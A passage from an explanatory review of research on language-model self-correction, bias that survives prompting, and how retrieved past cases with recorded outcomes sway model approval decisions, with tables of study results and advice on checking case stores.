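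where both sums run over all pairs, including each item with itself. Errors of −2 and +2 give 0, because they are symmetrical. Errors of +4 and +4 give 1, because they are identical and on the same side. Errors of +10, −5 and −5 average zero but give 0.25, since one large overrating offsets two smaller underratings.

Over ten rounds of revision on translations from Yoruba, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 and its skewness from 0.45 to 0.69. Gemini's bias rose from 9.6 to 17.6. These figures rely on one graduate student's ratings of 50 translations at each stage, but an automatic measure showed the same trend. The revisions made the text more fluent without improving the translations. In one example, the original described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic, but GPT-4 wrote about four rats that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions it changed "he added" to "he clarified" and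 then "he elaborated", and raised its own score from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human rating stayed at −11.

Selecting the highest-scoring version would produce some of the increase by itself, even if the model's preference for its own work did not grow. If a model's scores contain errors, this selection favours the versions it has overrated. Xu and colleagues also found that bias increased without any revision. When Llama 2 7B chose the translation it scored highest from a batch, its bias was 8.8 with a batch of one and 20.9 with a batch of 32. A single review should therefore add much less bias than ten rounds of selection.

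Larger models were less prone to the bias. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 it levelled off after the fifth round, while it kept growing in the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Outside feedback helped more. When a separate model marked the location, type and severity of each error, the translations actually improved, and the score for GPT-4's version of the mouse sentence rose from −11 to −1. But the separate model had access to a correct translation, which isn't available for most new judgements.

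### What newer models can do

Huang and colleagues' general claim that language models cannot correct themselves without outside feedback no longer holds. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, without such feedback. For the models as a group, self-correction improved results on every test.

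The gains were largest when models could check their answers. In one task, models had to find values that make a logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to verify. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 92.7%, and no model changed more than about 2% of its answers from right to wrong. On tests of general reasoning and expert knowledge, models did so with up to 13%. Across about 23 kinds of reasoning task, gains tended to be larger when answers were easier to check, while tasks such as recommending a film showed little gain or a loss. In the word game Codenames, which has no single right clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on about 99% of turns and did worse.

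*More Yap Less Meaning*, a 2026 study of mathematical and everyday reasoning, found that small models still have a rather limited ability to reflect. Developers can also train models to correct themselves, using one of the several methods described in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), but they then lose the advantage of changing only the prompt.

Good feedback can reduce a model's bias toward one kind of error as well as its total number of errors. In *LUCID* (2026), a model judged whether 1,000 steps of reasoning were sound. It made 210 mistakes, and 144 of them were false alarms, in which it called a sound step unsound. After feedback, it made 143 mistakes, of which 76 were false alarms. It missed about as many unsound steps as before, so the improvement came almost entirely from fewer false alarms.

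### Right answers without recognising the stereotype

Even when reflection improves the answers, the model may not have understood what was wrong with them. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that self-correction worked very well in three small models by the usual measure. On BBQ questions about age, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 87.0% when the researchers told it to avoid stereotypes and had it answer again over several rounds. Accuracy reached 99.3% when they added step-by-step reasoning.

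Liu and colleagues asked Mistral which group in a story was the target of a stereotype. For four of the six kinds of bias, it did worse with a self-correction exchange in its prompt than without one. In a similar test on offensive text, it often couldn't tell which of two responses it had written was less toxic, although it had made many of its responses less toxic. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on superficial associations between words.

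Feedback from a larger model improved the answers too, but Mistral didn't use it well. Liu and colleagues compared Mistral's internal activity with its activity for a sentence stating the right answer, and found that combining the feedback with Mistral's own reasoning often made the two less similar. Mistral also followed its own reasoning more closely than the feedback, even though the feedback was more useful.

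A model can correctly answer "unknown" by noticing that the story doesn't say who the secretary was, even if it doesn't know which group people stereotype as secretaries. The recognition test is therefore less damaging than it looks. However, "unknown" was the right answer to every BBQ question in the study, so a model could have reached 99% by learning to give that answer whenever someone mentions stereotypes. That habit wouldn't help it judge claims or predict votes.

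### A second opinion

If a model's own habits interfere with reviewing its answers, another model might review them better. *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2025) compared reviewers on 2,118 BBQ questions that the stories don't answer. The reviewer scored the reasoning 0 or 1 for being coherent, for taking everything relevant into account and for avoiding stereotypes. The first model revised any answer that didn't get full marks, up to three times.

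The table shows the percentage of correct answers. When the same model is used for the first answer and the review, the reviewer is a separate copy that isn't given the earlier conversation.

| First model | Before review | Itself, same conversation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.4 | 52.7 | 58.4 | 86.2 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.9 | 90.1 | 80.6 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
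| Llama 3 70B | 82.4 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 94.1 | 93.6 |

The more biased GPT-3.5 was a poor reviewer for the other two models. With its feedback, GPT-4o-mini scored below the 83.3% it reached when answering without reasoning or review. GPT-3.5 itself improved greatly with a better reviewer.

Much of the benefit of a second opinion came from using a fresh copy of the same model. GPT-4o-mini got 90.1% right when it reviewed its answers in the same conversation, 93.5% when a fresh copy reviewed them and 94.8% when Llama did. In one story, a Hindu and a Mormon visit a farm, and the model has to say who was looking for an animal to sacrifice. GPT-4o-mini chose the Hindu and, in the same conversation, gave its reasoning full marks. A fresh copy gave the same reasoning zero because the story contained no evidence about either person.

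This fits with Yin and colleagues' finding that labelling a verdict as Claude's own made no difference to Claude's response. They changed only the label, while Anantaprayoon and colleagues changed what the reviewer was shown. The problem seems to be the earlier conversation, more than any preference for one's own work. As in the study of moral self-correction, though, a reviewer that always answered that more evidence was needed would have scored perfectly here.

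### How much bias survives a prompt

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, asked whether prompts change a model's biases or merely cover them up. They used 3,160 sentences in which "he" or "she" refers to one of two people identified by their jobs. For each job, they calculated

bias = how often the model picks that job for "he" − how often it picks it for "she"

They measured this once from the probabilities the model gives to each job as the next words, and again after turning the sentence into a multiple-choice question. Across 40 jobs, the correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 for all four models, so the jobs that a model associated with men before prompting were almost always the ones it associated with men afterwards.

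A high correlation shows that the pattern of bias across jobs persists, but the size of the bias can still change a good deal. If a prompt changed the scores for three jobs from +40, +20 and −30 to +20, +10 and −15, the bias would halve, yet the old and new scores would have a correlation of 1. Something like this happened with Llama 3 70B, whose average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9. In Llama 3 8B, 100 worked examples that went against the stereotypes, chosen to feature the most biased jobs, lowered the average from 27.8 to 15.1, while the correlation stayed at 0.91.

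Reflection did not reduce bias in Llama 3 8B, and two versions of it raised the average bias slightly, to 28.5 and 28.6. The placeholder method, which Zhang and colleagues also tried, had a much larger effect. So did putting a reversed stereotype in the prompt, such as a statement that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The table shows the correlation with the model's original bias.

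| Model | Ordinary prompt | Placeholders | Reversed stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.56 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Neither method broke the pattern in every model. Placeholders made a real difference only in Llama 3 8B, where the average bias fell to 5.7. Reversed stereotypes barely changed Falcon's pattern and reversed Llama 3 70B's, leaving it biased in the opposite direction. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better understanding and reasoning respond better to these prompts. That fits Falcon, which did worst on a general test of those abilities, but Llama 3 70B did best on that test and responded less to placeholders than Llama 3 8B. A more modest explanation is that models start with different biases and the same instruction shifts them by different amounts,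 so a fixed prompt will correct some models too little and others too much.

### What is left of the objection

Self-critique raised nearly every score for the newer models that Yin and colleagues tested, which is the best reply to the sceptics. Those models also avoided the main failing that Huang and colleagues had found, which was spoiling correct answers when reviewing them. On the test with invented citations, Claude's critique overturned no correct verdicts.

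The objection still applies when the model can't check its answer. Claude's critique failed to correct most of its mistakes on that test, even though the model could often identify the citation as false. Yin and colleagues used factual questions with clear right answers, and they caution that the results may not carry over to more subjective judgements. Stav and colleagues' results suggest that self-review helps least with those judgements. If a model predicts a vote wrongly because it misunderstands a country's aims, rereading the prediction without new evidence only checks it against the same misunderstanding.

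## Does the model follow a past case's outcome or its facts?

Whether retrieval corrects bias depends partly on whether the model follows a past case's outcome or its facts. A model that copies the recorded outcome will repeat every mistake in the record, while one that compares the facts might decide the new case correctly even if the earlier decision was wrong. *Case Law Grounding* takes recorded outcomes as given, and the Security Council experiment recorded some abstentions as votes in favour.

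Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested whether models follow a past case's outcome or its facts by changing each independently.

### A refund request and its near-copies

Yao and colleagues paraphrased nine public policies as lists of five or six criteria each. The policies included Airbnb's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties. They wrote 310 requests with the help of an AI assistant, and had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide each one four times without any past cases. They kept the 65 requests that the model approved at least once and refused at least once.

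In one of these, a guest has rented an apartment for five nights, and the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reported the problem on the first day and sent a video. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six decisions.

Each request came with six near-copies that differed from it in a few details. Under the rules, three should be approved and three denied. In the hot-water versions that should be approved, the host cancelled the day before arrival, there was no hot water during a whole winter stay, or there was no running water at all. In those that should be denied, the shower head sprayed slightly to one side, the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour, or the guest complained three weeks after leaving and had no evidence.

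Each time, the model saw three near-copies, all from the same side. Their recorded outcomes were all "approve", all "deny" or all missing. The model was always instructed to decide by applying the written criteria to the facts.

When DeepSeek saw the three undeserving cases with denials recorded, it never approved the hot-water refund in six decisions. When it saw the same cases with approvals recorded, it approved all six times. The label effect measures this kind of change:

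label effect = approval rate with "approve" outcomes − approval rate with "deny" outcomes

Yao and colleagues calculate the label effect separately for deserving and undeserving past cases, then average the two results. A positive effect means that decisions move towards the recorded outcomes.

They also showed the cases without outcomes. DeepSeek approved the refund six times out of six next to the undeserving cases, and never next to the deserving ones. The facts contrast measures this difference:

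facts contrast = approval rate next to deserving cases − approval rate next to undeserving cases

For the hot-water request, the difference is 0 − 100, or −100 points. The negative sign means the model became stricter after reading about stronger claims. It called ten minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience compared with the cases of guests who had no water at all.

### Wrong outcomes had more influence than right ones

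The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the 65 requests. Without past cases, it approved 51.5%.

| Requests approved (%) | Next to deserving cases | Next to undeserving cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes all "approve" | 40.0 | 76.7 |
| No outcomes shown | 34.6 | 58.5 |
| Outcomes all "deny" | 6.4 | 32.1 |

Changing the outcomes raised approval by 33.6 points in the left column and 44.6 in the right, for an average label effect of 39.1 points. The facts contrast, from the middle row, is about −24 points. The label effect was positive and the facts contrast negative under all nine policies.

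The two effects work against each other when the past decisions are correct. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of cases after seeing deserving cases that had been approved and 32.1% after seeing undeserving cases that had been denied, a difference of only about 8 points. Both figures are below the 51.5% it approved with no past cases, so even three rightly approved cases made it stricter.

When past cases were decided wrongly, the two effects add up. DeepSeek approved 76.7% of the time when shown undeserving cases that had been approved, and 6.4% when shown deserving cases that had been denied, a difference of 70 points. These results suggest that the model will not correct for a biased record. If earlier staff were too lenient, the store will contain weak claims that they approved, the combination that made DeepSeek most lenient. If they were too harsh on some customers, it will contain strong claims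 that they refused, which made DeepSeek harshest.

The label effect also stayed large when the setup changed. It rose to 51.9 points when the near-copies differed from the request only on the criterion that made it a close call, and it was 53.7 points for requests to six invented organisations. It hardly depended on whether the past cases appeared in a user's message or as the output of a search tool. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering lowered it from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

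### Warnings and searched stores

Yao and colleagues tried two instructions telling the model not to trust past outcomes. Both reduced the label effect, which was 39.0 points without them, but more than half of it remained. Warning the model that past decisions in the database might be wrong, and that the written criteria decide, lowered the effect to 21.8 points. Directly ordering it not to rely on past decisions lowered the effect to 29.1. Explaining why the record might mislead may work better than forbidding its use, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

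Choosing the past cases by hand could have exaggerated the problem, so Yao and colleagues also put all 780 near-copies into a store and let a keyword search pick three for each request. Changing the outcomes from all denials to all approvals raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 71.0 points. Reversing every outcome in the store moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the false outcomes. This effect was probably smaller because many searches returned a mix of approvals and denials, which is still a mix when reversed.

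For 61 of the 65 requests, all three search results were near-copies of the request. When Yao and colleagues removed each request's near-copies from the search, the label effect fell to 25.1 points and the effect of reversing the store fell to 15.6. Cases chosen at random from another request under the same policy had a label effect of only 6.3 points, which could be due to chance. Recorded outcomes therefore matter most when the cases are very similar to the request, and a good search tends to find such cases.

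### Stronger models ignore the outcomes but not the facts

Yao and colleagues gave the same requests to three Claude and three GPT models, listed here from smallest to largest within each family. "Same rule" refers to the near-copies that differ only on the deciding criterion. An asterisk marks effects that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

| Points | Label effect | Label effect, same rule | Facts contrast | Facts contrast, same rule |
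|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* | −3.6* | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* | +2.3* | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The smallest model in each family followed the recorded outcomes, as DeepSeek had. The largest in each family did not, and Sol moved slightly away from the outcomes in one version. This gives some support to the idea that a capable model can resist a bad record, but an average near zero can hide changes in opposite directions. With the same-rule cases, "approve" outcomes made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20. Opus also showed a label effect of 11.3 points with the searched store, although the margin of error only just reached zero.

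All six models had a negative facts contrast in both versions, from 13 to 41 points. Sol and Opus, which seemed to ignore the outcomes, had the largest contrasts with the same-rule cases. So these models don't just ignore the past cases and apply the rules.

### Why removing the outcomes doesn't make cases neutral

Deleting the recorded outcomes doesn't make past cases safe to use, because their facts can also sway a model's judgement. Under written rules, the facts of someone else's claim shouldn't change whether this guest deserves a refund, but in the facts contrast they changed the decisions of every model in the table.

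Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may be identifying what the request lacks compared with the past cases. Other guests had no water at all and this guest had some, so the model may give that difference weight whether or not the rules do. Alternatively, the stronger cases may raise the model's threshold for a serious complaint, so that it treats an ordinary one as trivial.

Their data don't show which explanation is right. Among the requests with a human answer for comparison, DeepSeek's facts contrast was about −25 points both where people would approve and where they would deny. The contrast was still −16.7 points when the cases came from a different request under the same policy. The second result fits a raised bar a little better, since such cases give the model less to compare detail by detail.

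*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an older example of the same pattern. Models rating how relevant documents were to a search tended to give lower ratings to documents that came after highly relevant ones, although one Llama 2 model did the opposite with longer batches.

The contrast didn't lead to better decisions for Sol. Without past cases, Sol agreed with the human answer in 94.9% of its decisions, and it agreed less often in all four tests with unlabelled cases. Agreement also fell when the search returned cases with their correct outcomes, by 15.4 points for Sol and 19.7 for Opus compared with using no past cases. Opus did better, by 12.0 points, when the outcomes were reversed. Perhaps outcomes that plainly contradicted the rules reduced the cases' influence on it, but Yao and colleagues didn't test this.

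### Earlier findings on copied labels

Researchers had been arguing for years about whether models copy the outcomes of the examples they are shown, mostly using simpler tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive. In that task, the prompt shows the model some labelled reviews, and the model labels a new one.

Early work suggested that the labels on examples matter little. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones, and the performance of 12 models usually fell by no more than 5 points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels were possible and how to format the answer.

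But Min and colleagues had picked their examples at random. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) picked the examples most similar to the new text, and wrong labels then hurt performance much more. When one example was identical to the text being labelled, two models repeated that example's label over 90% of the time if it was right and over 70% if it was wrong. Yao and colleagues' results with near-copies and unrelated cases follow the same pattern.

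*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports a test in which every example had the opposite of its true label. Small models mostly ignored these labels and answered as usual, but one large OpenAI model adopted them, and its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The effect of model size seems to have reversed in Yao and colleagues' experiment, where it was the smaller models that followed the outcomes.

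A difference between the tasks could explain this. In the older test, the examples were the only guide to what the labels meant, so a model that adopted the reversal was arguably following the prompt. Yao and colleagues' prompts contained written rules and an instruction to apply them. A capable model may be better at working out which part of the prompt takes priority. Training may also matter, because the 2023 paper found that models trained to follow instructions were less likely to adopt reversed labels.

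A model's size is only a rough guide to whether it will copy an example. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models made-up word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", along with examples of three of the four combinations of size and number. A model asked for the missing combination could apply the definitions or copy the closest example. Six models clearly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the correct one and three had no strong preference. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

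Following an earlier decision isn't always a mistake, either. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-4o acted as an appeal judge in a war crimes case. It received a precedent that supported either upholding or overturning the conviction, and case papers that portrayed the defendant as either remorseful or contemptuous. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported that, and significantly less often when it didn't. The defendant's character had no detectable effect, although it had influenced 31 American federal judges in the original experiment. Following the precedent was proper here because courts have good reason to treat like cases alike. The precedent also included its legal reasoning, which may have guided GPT-4o more than the outcome did. Past decisions in a refund desk's database rarely have a court precedent's authority, and they may be recorded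 without reasons.

### Close calls, near-copies and unclear answers

Yao and colleagues chose requests on which DeepSeek's verdicts wavered, and past cases should shift such verdicts more easily. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found a similar pattern across 12 models. A run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts earlier in a conversation moved the next verdict the same way by about 5 points on average, and the effect was roughly twice as strong on items where the model was uncertain. The 39-point figure therefore likely overstates the effect on ordinary requests, most of which are probably clear.

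However, the effect isn't limited to close calls. Four decisions per request are too few to identify close calls reliably. When Yao and colleagues collected 34 more decisions for each of the 65 requests, only 24 requests still had approval rates between 25% and 75%. The label effect was 35.1 points for those 24 and 41.5 points for the other 41.

The selection of requests makes the comparison between models harder to interpret. A request that splits DeepSeek's decisions may be easy for Sol, so the recorded outcomes would have less room to influence Sol. This might explain part of the difference between small and large models, but it can't explain all of it, because the facts of the same cases moved Sol's decisions by up to 41 points.

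Another limit is that the researchers wrote the near-copies for the experiment. Few real stores of past cases will hold several that match a new case in all but a detail or two. The weaker results without a request's own near-copies are probably a better guide to most stores, though a company that handles thousands of similar refunds may come closer to the experiment.

Many of the requests also lack a clear right answer. Three people judged 40 of them using the written policy, which didn't directly decide 35. Their agreed answers are reasonable, and Sol's 94.9% agreement with them suggests they aren't arbitrary, but a model that gives a different answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The label effect and facts contrast don't depend on these answers. They show that irrelevant changes to the prompt altered the decision, which is a problem whichever decision was right.

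### Checks for a case store

Anyone running such a system can repeat the experiment on it by taking requests that the model sometimes approves and sometimes denies, showing it the same past cases marked as approved, marked as denied and with no outcome, and comparing its decisions. They should also include a test with no past cases, because retrieval made Sol and Opus agree with people less even when the record was correct.

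If the model follows recorded outcomes, those outcomes need checking, and checking a small share of them isn't enough. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, gave 30% of a store's examples plausible but wrong labels. Accuracy fell by 7.0 points for Jev, one of the systems Mazzoni and Failla tested for moderation, and by an average of 12.6 points for six other models. Correcting a random tenth of the store recovered only 0.7 points for Jev, and correcting the tenth retrieved most often recovered 1.0.

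Errors that favor the same answer deserve the most attention. When Bodner changed two or three correct labels in Jev's prompt, giving them all the same wrong label lowered the score by 13.2 points more than giving each a different one. A skewed record is therefore worse than one with the same number of scattered errors. Someone checking a store of past cases should compare its approval rates for similar claims from different groups, as well as look for individual mistakes.

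Deleting a doubtful case is better than keeping it. In Bodner's tests, removing correct examples did 13.1 points less damage than mislabelling them. But a person should decide which cases are doubtful. Automatically dropping examples that the unaided model disagreed with didn't help, and in a store meant to correct bias, it would tend to remove the cases that contradict the model's bias.

New decisions need checking before they enter the store, because otherwise the model will repeat its own errors. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a system that answers questions about medical records. With a fixed set of 100 examples, the system got 16.9% right. Storing every answer it gave lowered this to 13.0%, while storing only those that matched the known correct answers raised it to 38.9%. When a language model checked the answers instead,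 the system got 31.4% right. But when a language model also chose which old examples to delete, in a system that detects network attacks, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

Deleting a bad entry may come too late if it has already influenced other entries. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistaken lesson can shape a model's later actions, and how the model then draws the same lesson from those actions. The only evidence given for this cycle is a correlation between earlier and later lessons. Still, keeping a list of the past cases behind each decision would be sensible, so that anyone who finds an error can review the decisions it affected.

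Some case stores should return no verdict when no past case is similar enough. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a moderation system for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu in which similar past cases vote on each post, and no language model makes the final decision. Each case has its own similarity threshold and can vote only on posts that meet it. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person. When the policy changes, staff update the outcomes in the store. This design removes the contrast between following facts and following outcomes, because the facts only select the cases and the outcomes determine the verdict. Any bias in the outcomes therefore passes directly into the verdict.

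All of these checks need repeating when the model changes. Label effects differed by more than 30 points between Haiku and Opus, which belong to the same family. Even a minor update can change the effect. On the same items, version 1.14 of Jev lost 3.7 points more to wrong labels than version 1.13 did.

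## What does reflection add once the right answer is known?

When a model reflects on a past case with a known outcome, its prompt then contains the correct result, the model's own wrong guess, and its explanation of why it guessed wrong. Any of these could be responsible for an improvement. Ordinary retrieval already provides the correct result. The wrong guess might show the model the direction of its bias. The explanation requires an extra step for every past case and can be false even when the record is right, so it matters whether the explanation itself helps.

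Separating them would take several versions of the same experiment. In the Security Council simulation, the model could see one of the following for each past draft:

- the recorded vote
- the recorded vote and the model's guess
- the recorded vote, the guess and the delegate's speech
- the recorded vote, the guess, the speech and the model's explanation of its mistake

Each version adds one thing to the previous one, so comparing their scores would show the effect of each addition. Choi and colleagues ran only the last version and, apparently, the second, so their results can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the speech.

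### Mistakes with and without explanations

*LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the explanation, using mathematics problems. Each prompt began with eight worked examples. Some prompts had only correct answers, some had a wrong answer before each correct one, and some also included an explanation of the error.

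In one example, the question is how many calories are in a box of four bags, with 20 cookies per bag and 20 calories per cookie. The wrong answer comes from dividing the 400 calories in each bag by four. The correct answer is 1,600, or 80 cookies times 20 calories. The explanation identifies the mistake as dividing instead of multiplying.

Alazraki and colleagues tested seven models on four sets of problems, from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. The models had to judge whether an answer was correct, judge whether a single step was correct, fix a wrong answer or solve a new problem. The table shows averages of the published scores, which are weighted F1 (multiplied by 100) for the two judging tasks and the percentage correct for the other two.

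| Task | Correct answers only | Wrong and correct answers | Wrong and correct answers, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an answer | 59.0 | 64.5 | 58.3 |
| Judging a step | 45.8 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Repairing an answer | 35.3 | 39.7 | 37.5 |
| Solving a problem | 55.1 | 56.7 | 54.8 |

Showing mistakes without explaining them gave the best average on every task. It beat the version with explanations in 88% of the combinations of model, problem set and task, although its advantage in solving new problems was under 2 points.

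Including wrong answers also makes the prompt longer, so Alazraki and colleagues tried 14 correct examples instead of eight, which made the prompts about equally long. The prompts with wrong answers still did better in over 80% of combinations. The researchers didn't run a similar check on the explanations, which lengthen the prompt further, so some of the harm from adding explanations might come from length.

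Explaining the mistakes in a prompt may be unnecessary because the models can work out the explanations themselves. The models gave reasons for their judgements, and four people rated 300 of these reasons from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The average rating was 0.68 when prompts contained only correct answers. Adding mistakes raised it to 0.98, and also explaining the mistakes raised it only slightly further, to 1.01.

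It's less clear why explanations would do harm. *No Need for Explanations* (2025), the version published later that year, concludes that explanations "over-constrain the model". A model that has just read about dividing instead of multiplying might look for that error in a problem that contains a different one. It might also copy the format of the examples and write a critique instead of an answer. These are guesses, since the experiments show that explanations lowered the scores but not how.

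### Why a vote may need more explanation than a sum

These results seem to conflict with the Security Council experiment, where reflection raised both models' scores. But the correct answers in Alazraki and colleagues' prompts included all the working, so a model could find the error by comparing the right and wrong answers line by line. A recorded vote is only one word. From France's abstention, a model can learn that its guess was wrong, but it may have to look in the delegate's speech to find which part of the draft France disliked.

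*Explanations explained* (2025) fits this account. On four tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, good explanations consistently made three models more accurate, and the benefit was related to how much relevant and new information the explanations contained. The same principle could apply to explanations of a model's past mistakes, although the paper didn't test those. An explanation that a model writes from the recorded vote alone contains no new evidence about the country.

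The mathematics experiment also can't show whether it matters that a mistake is the model's own, because the wrong answers came from older Llama models and GPT-4 wrote the explanations. A model's own errors might be more useful, since they reveal the kinds of mistake it tends to make. But they could also do harm. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that an earlier wrong label can make a model more likely to choose it again.

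In *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) used a model's own errors. They showed Google's PaLM 2 its wrong answers beside the correct ones and had it write down why it had erred. When it later answered a new question, they showed it some past mistakes, asked whether it had made a similar one, and let it correct itself. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 56.3% to 65.1%, compared with 58.4% from taking the most common of three answers. GPT-4 gained 0.1 to 2.5 points on four tests. But the method also has the model recheck its new answer, so the gains may not come from the past mistakes alone. Tong and colleagues also didn't compare the effect of a model's own mistakes with that of another model's.

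### Reflection that changes the next step

Perhaps an explanation helps only if it changes what the model does next. Nemkova and Indukuri tested a version of this idea on their 310 conflict forecasts. The model reconsidered a forecast it had just made and never saw past mistakes with known results. Their study can suggest what a useful reflection contains, but it can't show what knowing the right answer adds.

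Llama 3.3 70B received 60 days of evidence on a conflict and had to predict whether deaths over the next 14 days would exceed 130% of a two-week baseline, which happened in 65 cases. The evidence was the same in all six versions of the test. F1 here measures only how well the model predicted these escalations. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| What Llama did after its first forecast | F1 | Escalations predicted correctly | False alarms |
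|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.278 | 25 | 90 |
| Reflected freely | 0.297 | 33 | 124 |
| Answered five set questions about the evidence | 0.296 | 33 | 125 |
| Also named its type of uncertainty, but always took the same action | 0.304 | 33 | 119 |
| Took the action for a randomly chosen type | 0.338 | 38 | 122 |
| Took the action for the type it had diagnosed | 0.379 | 44 | 123 |

The actions are instructions for reconsidering the forecast. If sources conflict, the model compares them one by one. If the evidence has changed over time, it gives more weight to recent events. If several forecasts seem plausible, it explores the alternatives. Nemkova and Indukuri conclude that taking different actions in different cases is what helps, not the questions or the names of the uncertainties.

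The evidence for each separate step is weak. Random actions scored 0.042 above the set questions, and matched actions scored another 0.041 above random ones, but the intervals for both differences include zero. With so few escalations, the test had only about a 7% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.041. The evidence for the total gain is stronger, as matched actions scored 0.101 above no reflection, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 0.185.

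But even that gain overstates the improvement. A model that predicted escalation every time would have an F1 of 0.347, higher than every version except the one with matched actions. Llama's lean towards predicting escalation grew, from 115 predictions without reflection to 167 with matched actions, when only 65 escalations occurred. Its correct forecasts fell from 180 to 166, but F1 doesn't reflect this loss because it excludes correct predictions that a conflict won't escalate. Llama's judgement did improve in one respect, since the share of its escalation predictions that proved right rose from 22% to 26%. Someone who cares much more about missed escalations than false alarms might still prefer the version with matched actions.

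It's also uncertain whether the improvement came from matching the action to the diagnosis. Llama gave the same diagnosis, that several forecasts were plausible, in 76.5% of cases, so it usually explored alternative forecasts. That may just be a better instruction than comparing sources. A comparison with a version that always explored alternatives would have tested this.

The gains were largest in Myanmar and Ukraine:

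| F1 | No reflection | Set questions | Types named, same action | Random action | Matched action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 0.000 | 0.154 | 0.162 | 0.316 | 0.353 |
| Ukraine | 0.167 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.432 | 0.500 |

Without reflection, Llama correctly predicted none of Myanmar's escalations. Random actions produced most of the improvement in both countries, so pushing the model away from its first answer seems to have mattered more than diagnosing the problem correctly. In Myanmar, always predicting escalation would score only about 0.23, so the improvement there didn't come only from predicting escalation more often. But Myanmar had just eight escalations, so one or two different forecasts would change its score considerably.

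GPT-4o leaned strongly the other way. Without reflection it caught only one of the 65 escalations, for an F1 of 0.028. The set questions raised F1 to 0.272, matched actions to 0.328 and random actions to 0.345. Nemkova and Indukuri call the advantage of random actions over the set questions significant. However, their test compares how often two versions are right, and by that measure random actions were significantly worse, since the published scores imply 162 correct forecasts with random actions and 187 with the set questions.

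Matched actions didn't do better than the set questions across 12 other countries either. Llama's F1 there was 0.260 without reflection, 0.290 with the set questions and 0.280 with matched actions.

The study suggests that reflecting on a past mistake may help a model more when the resulting note includes a check to apply to the next case. For example, "Check who sponsored the draft" could change how the model reads the next draft, while "I underestimated Russia's support" gives it little to do differently. The experiments did not compare these two kinds of note, so this remains to be tested.

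### Correcting overconfidence without explanations

A model can also use its record without explaining any of its mistakes. In *Whether LLMs Know If They Know*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked on a system that searches for information only when the model can't answer a question unaided, which requires the model to identify the questions it can answer. They gave 6,000 trivia questions to LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model from 2023. It could answer exactly half of them but classified 5,996 as answerable.

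The Debiased Historical In-Context Learning method starts with a log of about 60,000 earlier questions. The model has tried each question ten times, and the log marks the question "true" if all ten answers were right and "false" otherwise. For a new question, a program retrieves the 20 most similar logged questions and puts them in the prompt with their marks. The prompt doesn't contain the model's earlier answers or any account of what went wrong.

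The program also adjusts the model's final choice. Before a model picks a word, it gives each candidate a score. For every past question in the prompt, the program checks whether the model scored the wrong mark above the right one, and by how much. It then corrects the new scores, for example:

corrected score for "false" = original score + average shortfall of "false" on past questions marked "false"

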